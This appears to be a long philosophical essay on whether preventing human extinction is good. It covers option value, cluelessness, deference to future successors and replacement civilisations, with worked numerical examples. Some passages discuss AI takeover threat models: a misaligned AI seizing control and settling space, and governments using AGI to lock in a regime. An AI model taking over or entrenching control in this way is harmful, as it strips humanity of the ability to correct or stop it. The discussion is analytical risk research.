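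In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought writes this as a formula for how satisfied someone is with their spending:

**U = f(x) + g(y)**

Here x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. The function f levels off as x grows, while g rises at a roughly constant rate.

For example, suppose U = ln(x) + 0.01y. Another unit spent on oneself adds about 1/x, while one spent on moral aims always adds 0.01. This person will spend the first 100 units on themselves and everything after that on moral aims. With 50 units they give nothing away, with 200 they give half, and with a million they give 99.99%.

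If successors were like this, they might not find it very hard to give up settling space. Someone whose wealth fell from a million units to a thousand would still spend 100 units on themselves, so the loss would come entirely out of their moral spending. If they thought settlement was morally terrible, they would have almost no selfish reason to go ahead with it.

However, selfish desires might also keep growing with wealth. Someone might think that 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake. Many people might want to be the richest person alive. Each would be satisfied if they became the richest, but only one person can be at a time, so the others would always want more.

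Suppose the person in the example also has a selfish aim that adds 0.02 for every unit they spend on it, however much they have already spent. They will now spend 50 units on ordinary comforts, the rest on this aim, and nothing on moral aims, even if they have a trillion units. Real people probably wouldn't be so extreme, but the example shows that more wealth doesn't always make people more generous.

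Moral aims can also be mistaken. Successors who believed they had a sacred duty to fill the universe with life might resist stopping even more strongly than selfish successors would, since no amount of personal comfort would make up for abandoning that duty.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use billionaires' current giving to test whether greater wealth makes people more altruistic. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, they earn about $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or roughly 6% of that income. Within rich countries, wealthier people don't seem to give away a larger share, and may even give a smaller one. This is some of the only quantitative evidence on the question, although the 5% return is an assumption and some billionaires may plan to give more later. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it weakly suggests that greater wealth won't make people much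 more altruistic. They still expect altruistic spending to take up a larger share of resources than it does now, but they don't think this is a strong reason to expect it to take up most of them.

### Selection and drift

Successors' values will also depend on which groups survive and grow. Brauner and Grosse-Holz explain why this might seem to favour selfishness. Altruism probably evolved because our ancestors lived in small groups of relatives, where helping others often helped to spread one's own genes. Our ancestors couldn't work out when helping would benefit them, so it was useful for helping to feel good. More rational agents could choose to help only when it benefited them, and might eventually outcompete those who helped out of kindness.

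Paul Christiano replies that selection will favour patience over selfishness. An altruist who cares about the distant future has good reason to survive and gather resources now to do more good later. Carl Shulman adds that altruists settling space would be only very slightly worse at competing than agents who cared only about expansion. Tomasik accepts the logic of Christiano's argument but doubts that very patient altruists would have an advantage over governments and companies that plan for the medium term. Humane values have only a little control over the world today, so he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

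MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that altruists may save more than other people because they want to help future generations, so their share of the world's wealth could grow over time. But a patient person can also be selfish, or devoted to a mistaken ideology. DiGiovanni points out that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would be patient too, and so might a dictator who expected to live forever.

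Even if selection doesn't eliminate altruism, it could eliminate people who are willing to stop expanding. Suppose two civilisations start at the same size, and one decides on moral grounds not to expand. If the other doubles in size every thousand years, it will be 1,024 times as large after 10,000 years and will contain 99.9% of everyone alive. Its members might be kind and patient, but they would come from a culture that chose to expand. This is one way DiGiovanni's point about a bias towards spreading life could apply to space.

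Values could also change at random. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that people's conclusions after reflection might depend heavily on their starting views, so that moral views drift without improving. Digital minds might drift especially quickly, since they needn't share the brain structure that gives human cultures some values in common. A world government or another form of global coordination could limit both selection and drift, but the result would then depend on the values of whoever was in charge.

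Factory farming is some of the best evidence of how these pressures work in practice. DiGiovanni imagines someone in 1921 predicting that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering that humans cause, and says this person would have been profoundly wrong. Mogensen notes that our treatment of animals may also be a bad sign for how we would treat digital minds, which people might see mainly as tools.

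Some of the evidence is encouraging. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that plant-based and lab-grown meat will probably become cheaper than raising animals, which would make it easy to do the right thing. They also report that most people worldwide say they are concerned about farm animals, although less direct questions suggest that their concern may be much weaker. But meat consumption per person has been growing for more than 50 years. So people can say they care about a problem for decades while buying more of what causes it, and using the option to stop would require a much larger sacrifice than changing their diet.

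### Whether wisdom would arrive in time

Successors might become wise only after lock-in, when it was too late to change anything. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how lock-in might happen through artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and put it in charge of the police and the army. It could keep copies in many places in case someone destroyed one, and periodically restart the original to check that later versions still had the same goals.

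Rulers might also live indefinitely. MacAskill asks us to imagine that Stalin had uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who could design new people might not need to threaten anyone, because they could create citizens who approved of the regime.

This would prevent values from drifting, but it would preserve the rulers' values whether they were good or bad. MacAskill thinks that people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and they would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed with them. They also wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. A government confident of staying in power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty.

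Adding lock-in to the model from MacAskill's 2014 thesis shows how much timing matters. In that model, people learn after 300 years of research whether adding people makes the world better. If they can still act on the answer, survival is worth about +40 trillion units. But if an earlier lock-in means humanity will continue for its full two million years whatever the answer, survival is worth −120 trillion, the same as when nobody could learn anything.

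Survival is therefore better than extinction only if people have at least a 75% chance of still being able to act after 300 years. If the risk of lock-in is 10% per century, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73%, which isn't quite enough. If the risk is 5% per century, the chance is about 86%, and survival is worth roughly +17 trillion.

The result depends on the model's pessimistic starting point, an 80% credence that adding people is bad. Some kinds of lock-in might also leave people free to keep thinking and change course. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States might have influenced the very long run, if their liberal ideas shaped the institutions that AGI later enforced. A permanent constitution that protected open debate could preserve much of the option's value.

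MacAskill and Mogensen compared the likelihood of lock-in and extinction in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025). On 17 March 2025, MacAskill wrote that lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely than extinction". He expected it to come either from institutions enforced by AGI or from groups settling star systems that nobody else could conquer. Mogensen replied that his gut reaction was to consider extinction at least as likely, though this might depend on what MacAskill meant by lock-in, and he hadn't thought about it much. Neither gave a calculation to support his view.

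The participants' estimates of extinction are hard to compare because they counted different things:

| Participant | Event this century | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Moorhouse | No intelligent life from Earth is left, not even AI | Much less than 1% |
| MacAskill | A disaster after which intelligent life from Earth will eventually die out for good | 1% to 5% |
| Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development | Misaligned AI destroys the biosphere, if there is no enforced global moratorium | About 90% |

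Moorhouse's low figure is little comfort to someone relying on the option to stop. He finds it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that would leave no AI behind, so his estimate is compatible with a high chance that AI takes over. Colbourn's figure is closer to an estimate of that chance, but he seems far more pessimistic than the other two.

Control could also pass to a small group of people. MacAskill thinks very rapid AI progress would be fairly likely to concentrate power. Even if no tiny group took over, he expects one country or alliance would become far more powerful than the rest. He gives no probability for this, but he estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be. He expects most of that third to come from things other than extinction or an AI takeover. If he is right, people alive now may already be making some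 of the decisions that the option value argument would leave to wiser successors.

### Which world gets saved

Even a good estimate of what successors will be like on average might be the wrong one to use, because successors may be worse than average in the worlds where preventing extinction makes a difference. This is what happens in the model of well-run and badly run worlds. The economist Philip Trammell pointed out the problem in 2018, well before he and MacAskill built that model.

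Trammell (2018) gives an example in *Which World Gets Saved*. Violence may keep declining until people live in peace forever, or people may always have some tendency towards rage that leads to torture and world wars, however good their circumstances are. A nuclear war is more likely to threaten us if people are naturally violent, so someone who prevents one is more likely to have saved a violent world. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, so someone who deflects one saves a world that is about average.

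We can apply this to Brauner and Grosse-Holz's original table. Suppose good actors will control the future in half of all possible worlds and indifferent actors will control it in the other half. The risk of a war that causes extinction is 5% in the worlds with good actors and 20% in the worlds with indifferent ones. If a peace project removes a tenth of the risk in both kinds of world, then four out of five of the worlds it saves will have indifferent actors:

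| What we prevent | Chance of good actors in the worlds we save | Value of the option | Value of survival with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | 50% | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| Nuclear war | 20% | 1 | −32 |

We have to value the option less than half as much when we prevent the war as when we deflect the asteroid, even though we have learned nothing new about the future. The numbers are made up, but the option loses value whenever the things that endanger a world also make its successors worse.

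One reader doubted that this would matter much in practice. They thought we could mostly predict the world's long-run value from very general considerations, such as agents' tendency to seek what makes them happy. If those considerations apply equally in violent and peaceful worlds, saving either kind is worth about the same.

The opposite effect is also possible. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make the future 5% worse by giving the authorities more control and reducing cultural diversity. If such governments were common, the worlds that needed saving from bioterrorism would tend to be the freer ones without them, and their successors might be better than average.

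It also matters how we prevent the catastrophe. Trammell asks how far we should treat a project's early successes as evidence about the world it saves. If we prevent a war by making people more cooperative, their descendants may be more likely to agree to stop a terrible project. A missile defence system could prevent the same war without changing anyone's character. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* makes the related point that projects can differ in how they affect the value of the future if we survive. In the example above, if the peace project also raised the chance of good actors in the worlds it saved from 20% to 50%, the option would be worth as much there as in the worlds we saved from an asteroid.

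## Whether we can defer to successors whose reasons we cannot foresee

Successors might decide better than we would because they know of considerations that haven't occurred to anyone yet. In the option value argument, this is a reason to favour survival. But if many important considerations are still unknown, we may also be unable to tell whether keeping humanity alive to discover them is good overall.

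DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out a general version of this worry, which he calls the unawareness argument. It concerns impartial altruism, which judges an act by its effects on everyone, however distant in space or time. The argument has three premises. First, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would rate it higher. Second, if our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason to favour either act, and no reason to call them equal. Third, our picture is that coarse for any two acts. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism can't guide our choices, although honesty, compassion and other values still can.

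Persuading people to eat less beef seems good for animals. But a cow provides far more meat than a chicken, so if people switch to chicken, many more animals will suffer. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in July 2026, DiGiovanni suggested this as an example of a new consideration that probably reversed many people's verdict. He expects more such reversals, especially about the far future.

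One questioner had the opposite impression, that effective altruists had known about the chicken problem for years and that most of what they discussed in 2026 was a more precise version of what they had discussed in 2016. DiGiovanni replied that people often know about a risk vaguely but don't take it seriously enough until somebody works out how it would happen. Another participant thought a few years was too short a test, and mentioned gunpowder, which people discovered while looking for a way to live forever.

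DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown considerations cancel out, because not knowing which way they point is different from knowing that they balance. If you can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier, you needn't believe that they weigh the same, and you may still be unable to tell after slipping a paperback into one of them. People who think we should always have a single best guess would reply that the paperback makes that suitcase slightly more likely to be the heavier one, so you should bet on it.

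In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni replaces the single expected value with a range, to allow for unawareness. On this account, one strategy is better than another only if it is better on every reasonable way of filling in what we are unaware of. Suppose survival is worth between −100 and +80 compared with extinction. Adding an option worth 2.5, as in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's table, shifts the range to between −97.5 and +82.5, so we still can't say whether survival is better.

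### Helping successors who will know more

An obvious response is to put better-informed people in a position to act. DiGiovanni discusses two groups of strategies for this. High-footprint strategies are attempts to gain influence for our values, for example by building a movement or shaping how governments handle AI. Low-footprint strategies are attempts to leave our successors with more money or knowledge while changing as little else as possible, for example by saving or doing research.

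High-footprint strategies can backfire because there are many kinds of power, and gaining one may mean losing another. Helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might strengthen liberal democratic values but also make a misaligned AI more likely. A movement that warns people about a dangerous technology may make some of them want to build it.

DiGiovanni gives a toy example in which we know exactly how a project would change the probabilities but still can't tell whether the project is good. It moves 10 percentage points from a future run by a misaligned AI to a benevolent future, and one percentage point from the misaligned future to a malevolent one. Suppose the benevolent future is 10 units better than the misaligned one, and the malevolent future is somewhere between 50 and 200 units worse. The project is then worth between 0.1 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = +0.5 and 0.1 × 10 − 0.01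 × 200 = −1.

Low-footprint strategies, such as saving money or doing research, look safer. DiGiovanni accepts that they could lead our successors to projects that are good by the successors' standards, but he asks whether the strategies are good by ours. If you save money for a better opportunity, other people might copy you and leave an urgent project without funds. If you spend a year on research, you might choose a worse project than you would have chosen without it.

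He admits that raising these side effects can sound like nitpicking. He mainly worries that even saving and research could affect which values or institutions become locked in, and that nobody can estimate those effects well enough to say whether they outweigh the benefits. Some of the damage might also be irreversible by the time our successors understood it.

Magnus Vinding thinks this standard is too strict. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), he imagines a group of beings who face a lifetime of torture. You can do nothing, or you can do something whose expected effect lies between adding a nanosecond of torture and preventing all of it. If an act has to come out ahead on every reasonable estimate, you have no impartial reason to try to help them. Vinding would let preferences come in degrees instead. One formula he offers, for cases where neither act is better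 on every estimate, is:

**preference for A over B = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)**

A positive result favours A, and a result close to 1 favours it strongly. In a case that Vinding takes from DiGiovanni, you have to make a critical decision later and could spend the time until then thinking about it. If you don't think, the value of your decision might be anywhere between, say, −100 and +90. If you do, it will certainly do some good, say between +1 and +10. DiGiovanni's standard doesn't favour thinking, because on some estimates a decision made without thinking would have been worth 90. Vinding's formula gives (5.5 + 5) / (4.5 + 95), or about 0.11, which slightly favours thinking.

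But if the unreflective decision could be worth as much as +120, the result becomes −0.04, which makes not thinking very slightly better. DiGiovanni's reply to Vinding is similar. He sees no reason to think that either the best case or the worst case lies further from zero than the other, so even a verdict that comes in degrees may be too vague to use. Vinding thinks the arguments for saving and research are strong enough to overcome this, partly because those strategies would help people respond to whatever they discover.

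Vinding's essay shared second place in a competition for responses to the unawareness argument. According to Aldred's *Results* (2026), there were 76 entries, and the judges (DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton) hadn't significantly changed their minds.

### Trusting a verdict without knowing the reasons

*Two kinds of deference and the normative premise* (2026), signed jc, deals more directly with deference. It appeared on 17 August during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026).

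Some philosophers had already argued that refusing to compare two options violates attractive rules about how a rational person's preferences should fit together, including rules about deferring to one's better-informed self. DiGiovanni replied that such rules don't tell us which option has better consequences. jc agrees, but describes a different kind of deference, evidential deference, that does tell us this.

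Suppose you have to choose between two projects, and a researcher has studied evidence that you can't see. She judges projects by the same impartial standard as you, and you have independent grounds for thinking she knows more than you about how these two compare. She tells you that the first has better expected consequences. Her verdict is evidence about the consequences even though you can't reproduce her analysis, just as a doctor's advice is evidence about which treatment will work.

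We can't ask our successors for their verdict, and we may be unable even to imagine what they will learn. jc answers that we sometimes don't need to do either. Imagine a charity that could fund a school now, or spend a year investigating and then fund either the school or a clinic. Whatever its staff learn, they can still choose the school, so they will never choose anything they consider worse. We can predict that every well-informed version of the staff would endorse their final choice over the school without knowing which project they would pick or why.

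jc places two restrictions on this argument. The learning stage must not remove any options, and it must not have consequences of its own that are large enough to swamp the comparison. The charity would break the first restriction if the school had to close before the investigation ended, and the second if the investigation used up most of the money.

The people who decide must also deserve our trust. jc concedes that the argument doesn't apply to biased successors, and that if well-informed successors would disagree with one another, their views give no ranking of the options. In the charity example, the successors agree only because nobody has taken the school away.

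A reader objected that experts are as clueless as everyone else, since they can't foresee all the effects of an act either. jc's entry anticipates this by citing a comment in which DiGiovanni accepted that people with far more evidence and better models of the universe could plausibly compare some acts. But in *AMA* he says the bar for this seems very high. Being good at forecasting the next few years might not make someone good at judging effects across the cosmos, and he is unsure whether even advanced AI could do it. So successors might know much more than we do and still be unable to compare acts by their overall effects.

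jc and DiGiovanni disagree less than it first appears. DiGiovanni's complaint about saving and research is, in effect, that they break the second restriction, because their side effects could be larger than the benefit of learning. jc claims only that deference can give us an impartial reason in principle, and admits that it "restores little". Whether anyone today has good enough grounds to defer on an important choice is, in jc's view, a separate empirical question.

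### Is survival just waiting?

jc doesn't discuss human extinction, so applying the two restrictions to it is a further inference that the entry doesn't make. At first sight, survival fits the argument well. Extinction now is like funding the school at once, and survival is like investigating first, since people who learned that extinction would be better could still choose it. MacAskill's model with 300 years of research has the same structure.

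The first restriction fails if anything irreversible happens while people are learning. Once settlers have left for other stars, or a permanent government has taken power, successors may no longer be able to stop. Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that only extinction removes every option, but jc's reasoning requires the original choice to remain available. If successors cannot stop, all their remaining options might be worse than extinction.

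The second restriction is less of a problem than one might expect, as long as nobody does anything irreversible. In MacAskill's model, the people who live during the research are a tiny fraction of everyone still to come, so the quality of their lives probably won't determine the comparison. A settlement or constitution founded during those years could determine it, because it might shape everything that followed.

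Survival also doesn't let us choose who will decide. We can check a researcher's record before we trust her, but not the records of people who will live centuries from now. An estimate of what successors will be like on average isn't a reason to trust the ones who take control.

Levinstein, Salow and colleagues (2021) define deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision using that person's opinions instead of your own. You could defer to a chemist in this sense while keeping your own goals. But if humanity survives, our successors will make the decisions themselves, using their own goals as well as their better information. Even if an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips understood the universe perfectly, we would have good reason to trust its physics but not its choices.

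Preventing extinction therefore fits jc's argument less well than some other ways of waiting:

| Policy | Does it keep every option open? | Does it have only small effects of its own? | Can we check who will decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study two charity projects, then fund one | Yes, if both can wait | Usually | Often |
| Delay space settlement while people study it | Yes, if the delay is enforceable and reversible | Perhaps not, if enforcement requires a powerful world authority | Only partly |
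| Prevent extinction, with no limit on settlement | Only until settlement or another lock-in | Only if nothing irreversible happens | No |

jc's argument is still relevant to survival, since both restrictions might hold in some futures. Suppose there is a 40% chance that trustworthy successors will learn enough while they can still stop. If we ignore any harm done in the meantime, survival is no worse than extinction in those futures, so suppose it is worth between 0 and 10. In the other 60%, suppose we can say only that it is worth between −20 and +20. Overall, survival is then worth between 0.4 × 0 − 0.6 × 20 = −12 and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = +16. On DiGiovanni's standard, we still couldn't say that survival was better.

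### The judgement behind the option

Supporters might try to avoid estimates like these by saying that survival matters because it keeps people able to solve whatever problems arise. In January 2026 a commenter on the EA Forum replied that this is still implicitly a claim about everyone's welfare. People's ability to solve problems is good for the world as a whole only if they will eventually use it to do more good than harm, and reasonable people could reject the judgement that they will.

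Someone could instead value humanity's existence for its own sake. The commenter replies that this person would no longer be arguing from the welfare of all sentient beings, and would have to explain why humanity's existence matters regardless of what humans do to others. The commenter would rather help animals that are suffering now and set aside the long-term effects, which nobody can estimate. DiGiovanni is sympathetic to setting such effects aside but doubts there is a principled way to decide which ones to ignore.

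The learn-first argument seemed to avoid this judgement, because it doesn't require us to predict what successors will conclude. But in the case of survival, we still have to make the judgement when we estimate the chance that trustworthy people will learn enough before it is too late, which the example puts at 40%.

Critics of option value can't simply adopt the unawareness argument, though. If nobody can estimate the value of survival even roughly, nobody can say that the option adds only a little to it. Whether the option was worth 2.5 or 25 in the earlier tables depended on how much harm well-meaning successors might do, and on DiGiovanni's view we can't estimate that well enough either. His argument also doesn't favor extinction, since it leaves open whether survival or extinction is better. To claim that the option has little expected value, critics have to assume, as its supporters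 do, that rough estimates of the far future are informative.

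## What remains of the case for preventing extinction

If the critics are right that the option to stop adds little, the case for preventing extinction has to rest on other reasons. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept the objection and still conclude that preventing extinction is good in expectation on many moral views. They argue that something worse might settle space in our place, that our successors might relieve existing suffering, and that work against extinction has other good effects. DiGiovanni, who gives more weight to suffering, has replied to each argument.

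### Who would settle space instead

The table of indifferent and good actors counted extinction as 0, which assumes that nobody else ever settles our part of the universe. But some life on Earth would survive most disasters that killed every human. Another species might eventually build a civilisation, or aliens might arrive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that we would like what these successors did less than what humans would do, because our reflected preferences probably depend partly on human culture and brains. Several readers of an early draft disagreed, because they imagined that their own reflected preferences would have nothing to do with being human.

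Brauner and Grosse-Holz express the argument as a simple model. A replacement civilisation would create less value for each unit of disvalue than humans would. It might also create less of both, since it would care mostly about things we neither want nor mind. The value of extinction is then the chance that a replacement appears, multiplied by the value of what it would do.

Suppose a pessimist expects humans in space to create 40 units of value and 60 of disvalue, for a net value of −20. A replacement would also create 100 units, but with a ratio of value to disvalue only half as good, so it would create 25 and 75, for a net value of −50. If there is a 20% chance that a replacement appears, the expected value of extinction is −10 instead of 0. Preventing extinction still looks bad to the pessimist, but it now lowers expected value by 10 units rather than 20.

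For an optimist who expects humans to create 60 units of value and 40 of disvalue, the prospect of a replacement could raise or lower the value of preventing extinction. If the replacement's ratio of value to disvalue is half as good as ours, its future is worth about −14, and the value of preventing extinction rises from 20 to about 23. If the ratio is 90% as good, the replacement's future is worth about +15, and the value of preventing extinction falls to 17.

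DiGiovanni replies by asking what it would take to change the pessimist's mind. If replacement colonisers would be x times as bad as humans, and p is the chance that they appear, survival is better than extinction only if:

**x > 1/p**

In the example, x is 2.5 and 1/p is 5, so the argument fails. For it to succeed, the pessimist would have to think that replacements were more than five times as bad as humans, or that they had more than a 40% chance of appearing. If p were 1%, replacements would have to be more than a hundred times as bad.

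Even this condition understates what the argument requires. A new species on Earth would probably need millions of years to reach our level of technology, and aliens might need billions, so they couldn't reach as much of the universe as we could. If they could settle only half as much space, they would have to be twice as bad there to do as much harm as we would.

We have little idea what p and x are. DiGiovanni notes that intelligent life might be extremely rare, although in some models many alien civilisations expand through space. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribe to strangers and partly to animals, but have also committed genocides and built factory farms. Other evolved species would probably want to spread life about as much as we do. We have seen only one species that might settle space, so we can't easily tell whether we are better or worse than average. The possibility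 of replacement should make pessimists less content with extinction, but it probably won't persuade many of them that survival is better.

### Suffering that already exists

On a strongly downside-focused view, settling space seems to have downsides and almost no benefits, because creating happy beings counts for little. That would change if the universe already contained suffering that our successors could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that fundamental physics might involve sentience, or that we might live in a simulation and be able to affect what lies outside it. They admit these ideas look strange, and think most of the expected benefit comes from possibilities nobody has thought of yet.

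They also give a rough estimate, which they describe as wild guesses:

1. There is a 20% chance that, with more knowledge and reflection, we would find that the universe is already full of beings or things we care about.
2. If so, successors will spend 25% of their altruistic resources on reducing the disvalue that already exists.
3. Successors will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on anti-altruistic ones, meaning aims directly opposed to what we would want on reflection.
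4. A given amount of resources can remove as much disvalue as it can create.

Of everything successors spend on these two kinds of aim, the share that relieves existing disvalue is 0.20 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/40), or about 5%, and the share that creates new disvalue is 1/40, or 2.5%. Successors would therefore relieve about twice as much disvalue as they created.

DiGiovanni accepts all of these guesses except the ratio of 40 to 1, which he would lower to 10 to 1 at most. His ratio reverses the result:

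| Altruistic to anti-altruistic spending | Disvalue relieved | Disvalue created |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 20 to 1 | 4.75% | 5% |
| 10 to 1 | 4.5% | 10% |

Successors would relieve as much disvalue as they create at a ratio of about 21 to 1, and no evidence could show whether the actual ratio will be above or below that. The first guess, the 20% chance, matters just as much. If it were 10% and the ratio stayed at 40 to 1, successors would relieve about 2.4% and create 2.5%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also call their 5% an upper bound, because there might not be enough existing disvalue to absorb a quarter of all altruistic spending.

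A larger gap in the estimate is that it counts new disvalue only when successors pursue aims opposed to ours. Factory farming wouldn't count, because farmers aim to produce meat and the suffering is a side effect. Yet according to the objection to option value, most expected disvalue comes from indifferent actors, who would cause it in this way. If side effects created only as much disvalue as opposed aims do, the total would double to 5% and cancel the benefit, even at 40 to 1.

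If humans died out, nobody would be left to help wild animals on Earth. DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest reasons for someone focused on suffering to want humanity to survive. But people might take wildlife with them into space or run detailed simulations of it. If there is a one in a million chance that they do so on the scale of a million Earths, the expected added suffering equals that of all wild animals on Earth, which is the most our successors could prevent here. DiGiovanni also doubts that our successors would end wild animal suffering on Earth, since many people want to leave nature alone.

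He still counts the chance of relieving existing suffering as a reason to favour survival, but he doesn't think it outweighs the suffering that survival might add.

### Lesser catastrophes and better coordination

Nuclear wars and pandemics are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. Work that prevents extinction from these causes therefore also prevents many lesser catastrophes. By Brauner and Grosse-Holz's rough estimate, the long-term benefit of preventing those catastrophes is about half as large as the benefit of preventing extinction.

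Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a lasting benefit because survivors might rebuild badly. Countries competing for scarce resources might rush to develop dangerous technologies. Survivors' values might also be worse than ours. The point about values comes from Nick Beckstead, who argues that recent social progress has been unusually good by historical standards. Since we hardly understand what caused this progress, we can't be confident that it would start again. Paul Christiano is more hopeful and thinks a rebuilt civilisation would recover most of the good that Earth could have done.

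Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), by MacAskill, is closer to Beckstead's view. MacAskill thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history were rerun, and that survivors of a global catastrophe would probably be less trusting and less open to new moral ideas. If so, their descendants would be less likely to reach the threshold for using the option to stop. Pessimists about the future therefore have a reason to prevent such catastrophes even if they don't think human survival is good.

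Efforts to prevent extinction also often require countries to cooperate, for example on limiting nuclear weapons or watching for new diseases. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a more peaceful and coordinated society to make wiser decisions about everything else, including AI.

DiGiovanni mostly agrees that these effects are good, but doubts that they make preventing extinction the right priority. Someone who wants more coordination could promote it directly, and the most plausible ways of reducing s-risks promote it too. A project chosen because it prevents extinction probably isn't the best way to prevent lesser catastrophes. Much work on preventing extinction also focuses on misaligned AI, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz exclude from this argument because it seems more likely to kill everyone than to leave a damaged civilisation behind.

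He adds that preventing a lesser catastrophe has a downside for people who expect space settlement to be terrible, because such a catastrophe might make settlement slightly less likely. He still thinks that preventing the catastrophes most likely to damage global cooperation is promising for people focused on suffering.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz test their conclusion on the most sceptical person they can imagine, someone with a strongly downside-focused, unusual and settled moral view. For this person they rank these side effects first, followed by relieving existing suffering, avoiding worse colonisers and, last, option value. They think narrowly targeted work to prevent extinction would probably still look "somewhat unexciting or neutral" to such a person, except where the danger is misaligned AI.

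### Why the cause of extinction matters

Preventing a pandemic that would leave nobody to settle space gives us whatever future our successors would create instead of nothing. A misaligned AI that took over would probably settle space itself, so preventing a takeover gives us our successors' future instead of one run by an indifferent AI.

In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's example, a future controlled by indifferent actors is worth −52.5, averaged over the two moral views, and a future controlled by good actors who can stop is worth +50. Moving a future from the first group to the second is therefore worth 102.5. If the good actors couldn't stop, it would be worth 97.5, so the option to stop adds only 5.

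Preventing a takeover doesn't guarantee that good actors will be in charge afterwards, of course. The benefit depends on how likely they are:

| Chance of good actors if we succeed | Value of preventing a pandemic that leaves no coloniser | Value of preventing an AI takeover | Part of either value that comes from the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −32 | +20.5 | 1 |
| 50% | −1.25 | +51.25 | 2.5 |
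| 90% | +39.75 | +92.25 | 4.5 |

Preventing the takeover is always worth 52.5 more, because that is the harm the AI would have done. With these numbers, even someone who thinks good actors have only a 20% chance has a strong reason to prevent the takeover. That reason would be almost as strong if successors could never stop anything.

The comparison treats all indifferent actors as equally bad, which is doubtful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think settlement inspired by human values would be better, on nearly every moral view, than settlement by an AI with arbitrary values. DiGiovanni suspects, very tentatively, that a misaligned AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would. In his guide to s-risks, he also argues that aligning AI with human intentions is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent s-risks from AI. For example, cruel people could use an obedient AI to do enormous harm.

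The two kinds of disaster may also overlap. Forethought considers a pandemic that kills every human but leaves AI systems able to keep civilisation running and expand it. Preventing that pandemic would be more like preventing a takeover. The values of those AI systems would matter greatly, even if the systems had never harmed anyone.

So we need to say what we want to survive. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the rule of maximising the chance that a civilisation originating with humans survives. Under this rule, we have no reason to prevent an AI from killing everyone, because the AI would continue the civilisation. People who worry about AI takeover usually care about who controls the future, not just whether somebody does.

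Someone who cares about control also has a reason to prevent s-risks, since human values typically no longer determine what happens in those futures either. DiGiovanni adds that it may be easier to prevent an AI from causing vast suffering than to ensure that no AI ever wants to disempower us. Option value therefore doesn't settle whether to work on preventing extinction or s-risks, even when the threat comes from AI.

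### Separating survival from what comes after

MacAskill and Assadi offer a formula that keeps these different benefits apart. Let P be the chance that we avoid existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we do. The subscript b stands for a baseline in which we waste our time or money, and x for the action we are considering. The action's total benefit is:

**(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)**

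The survival effect is the benefit of making a catastrophe less likely, and the trajectory effect is the benefit of making the future better if no catastrophe happens. The option to stop raises K because it removes some of the bad futures that survival might bring.

Their main example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but lock in a future 5% less valuable. If we set K_b at 100, the survival effect is 0.01 × 100 = +1 and the trajectory effect is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a net loss of 4. To be worth having, the government would have to remove an extinction risk of more than 5%.

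We can apply the same calculation to the option. For an optimist who gives good actors a 90% chance, survival is worth 39.75 with the option and 35.25 without it. Suppose a government removed a 1% risk of extinction but made space settlement impossible to stop later. The survival effect would be 0.01 × 39.75, or about +0.4, and the trajectory effect would be −4.5. The option adds only modestly to the value of survival, but this optimist still shouldn't give it up for a small reduction in extinction risk.

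Trajectory effects can also be positive, and MacAskill thinks there is more room to improve the trajectory than the chance of survival. MacAskill and Trammell's model puts the chance of survival at 80% and the value of the future, if we survive, at 10% of the best feasible one. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* explains that removing all risk to survival would then add 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every future in which we survive as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

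But an hour of work on the second problem doesn't necessarily do 36 times as much good, because nobody knows how to make every future as good as possible. MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that we may not be able to make much progress. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that preventing a particular disaster this century seems easier than reliably influencing what happens millions of years later.

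Readers of *Against Maxipok* raised two more practical problems. One pointed out that Bostrom offered his advice to avoid existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb, so replacing it would require a rule that worked better in practice, not just a few cases where his gives the wrong answer. Another thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last forever.

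### Making successors worth deferring to

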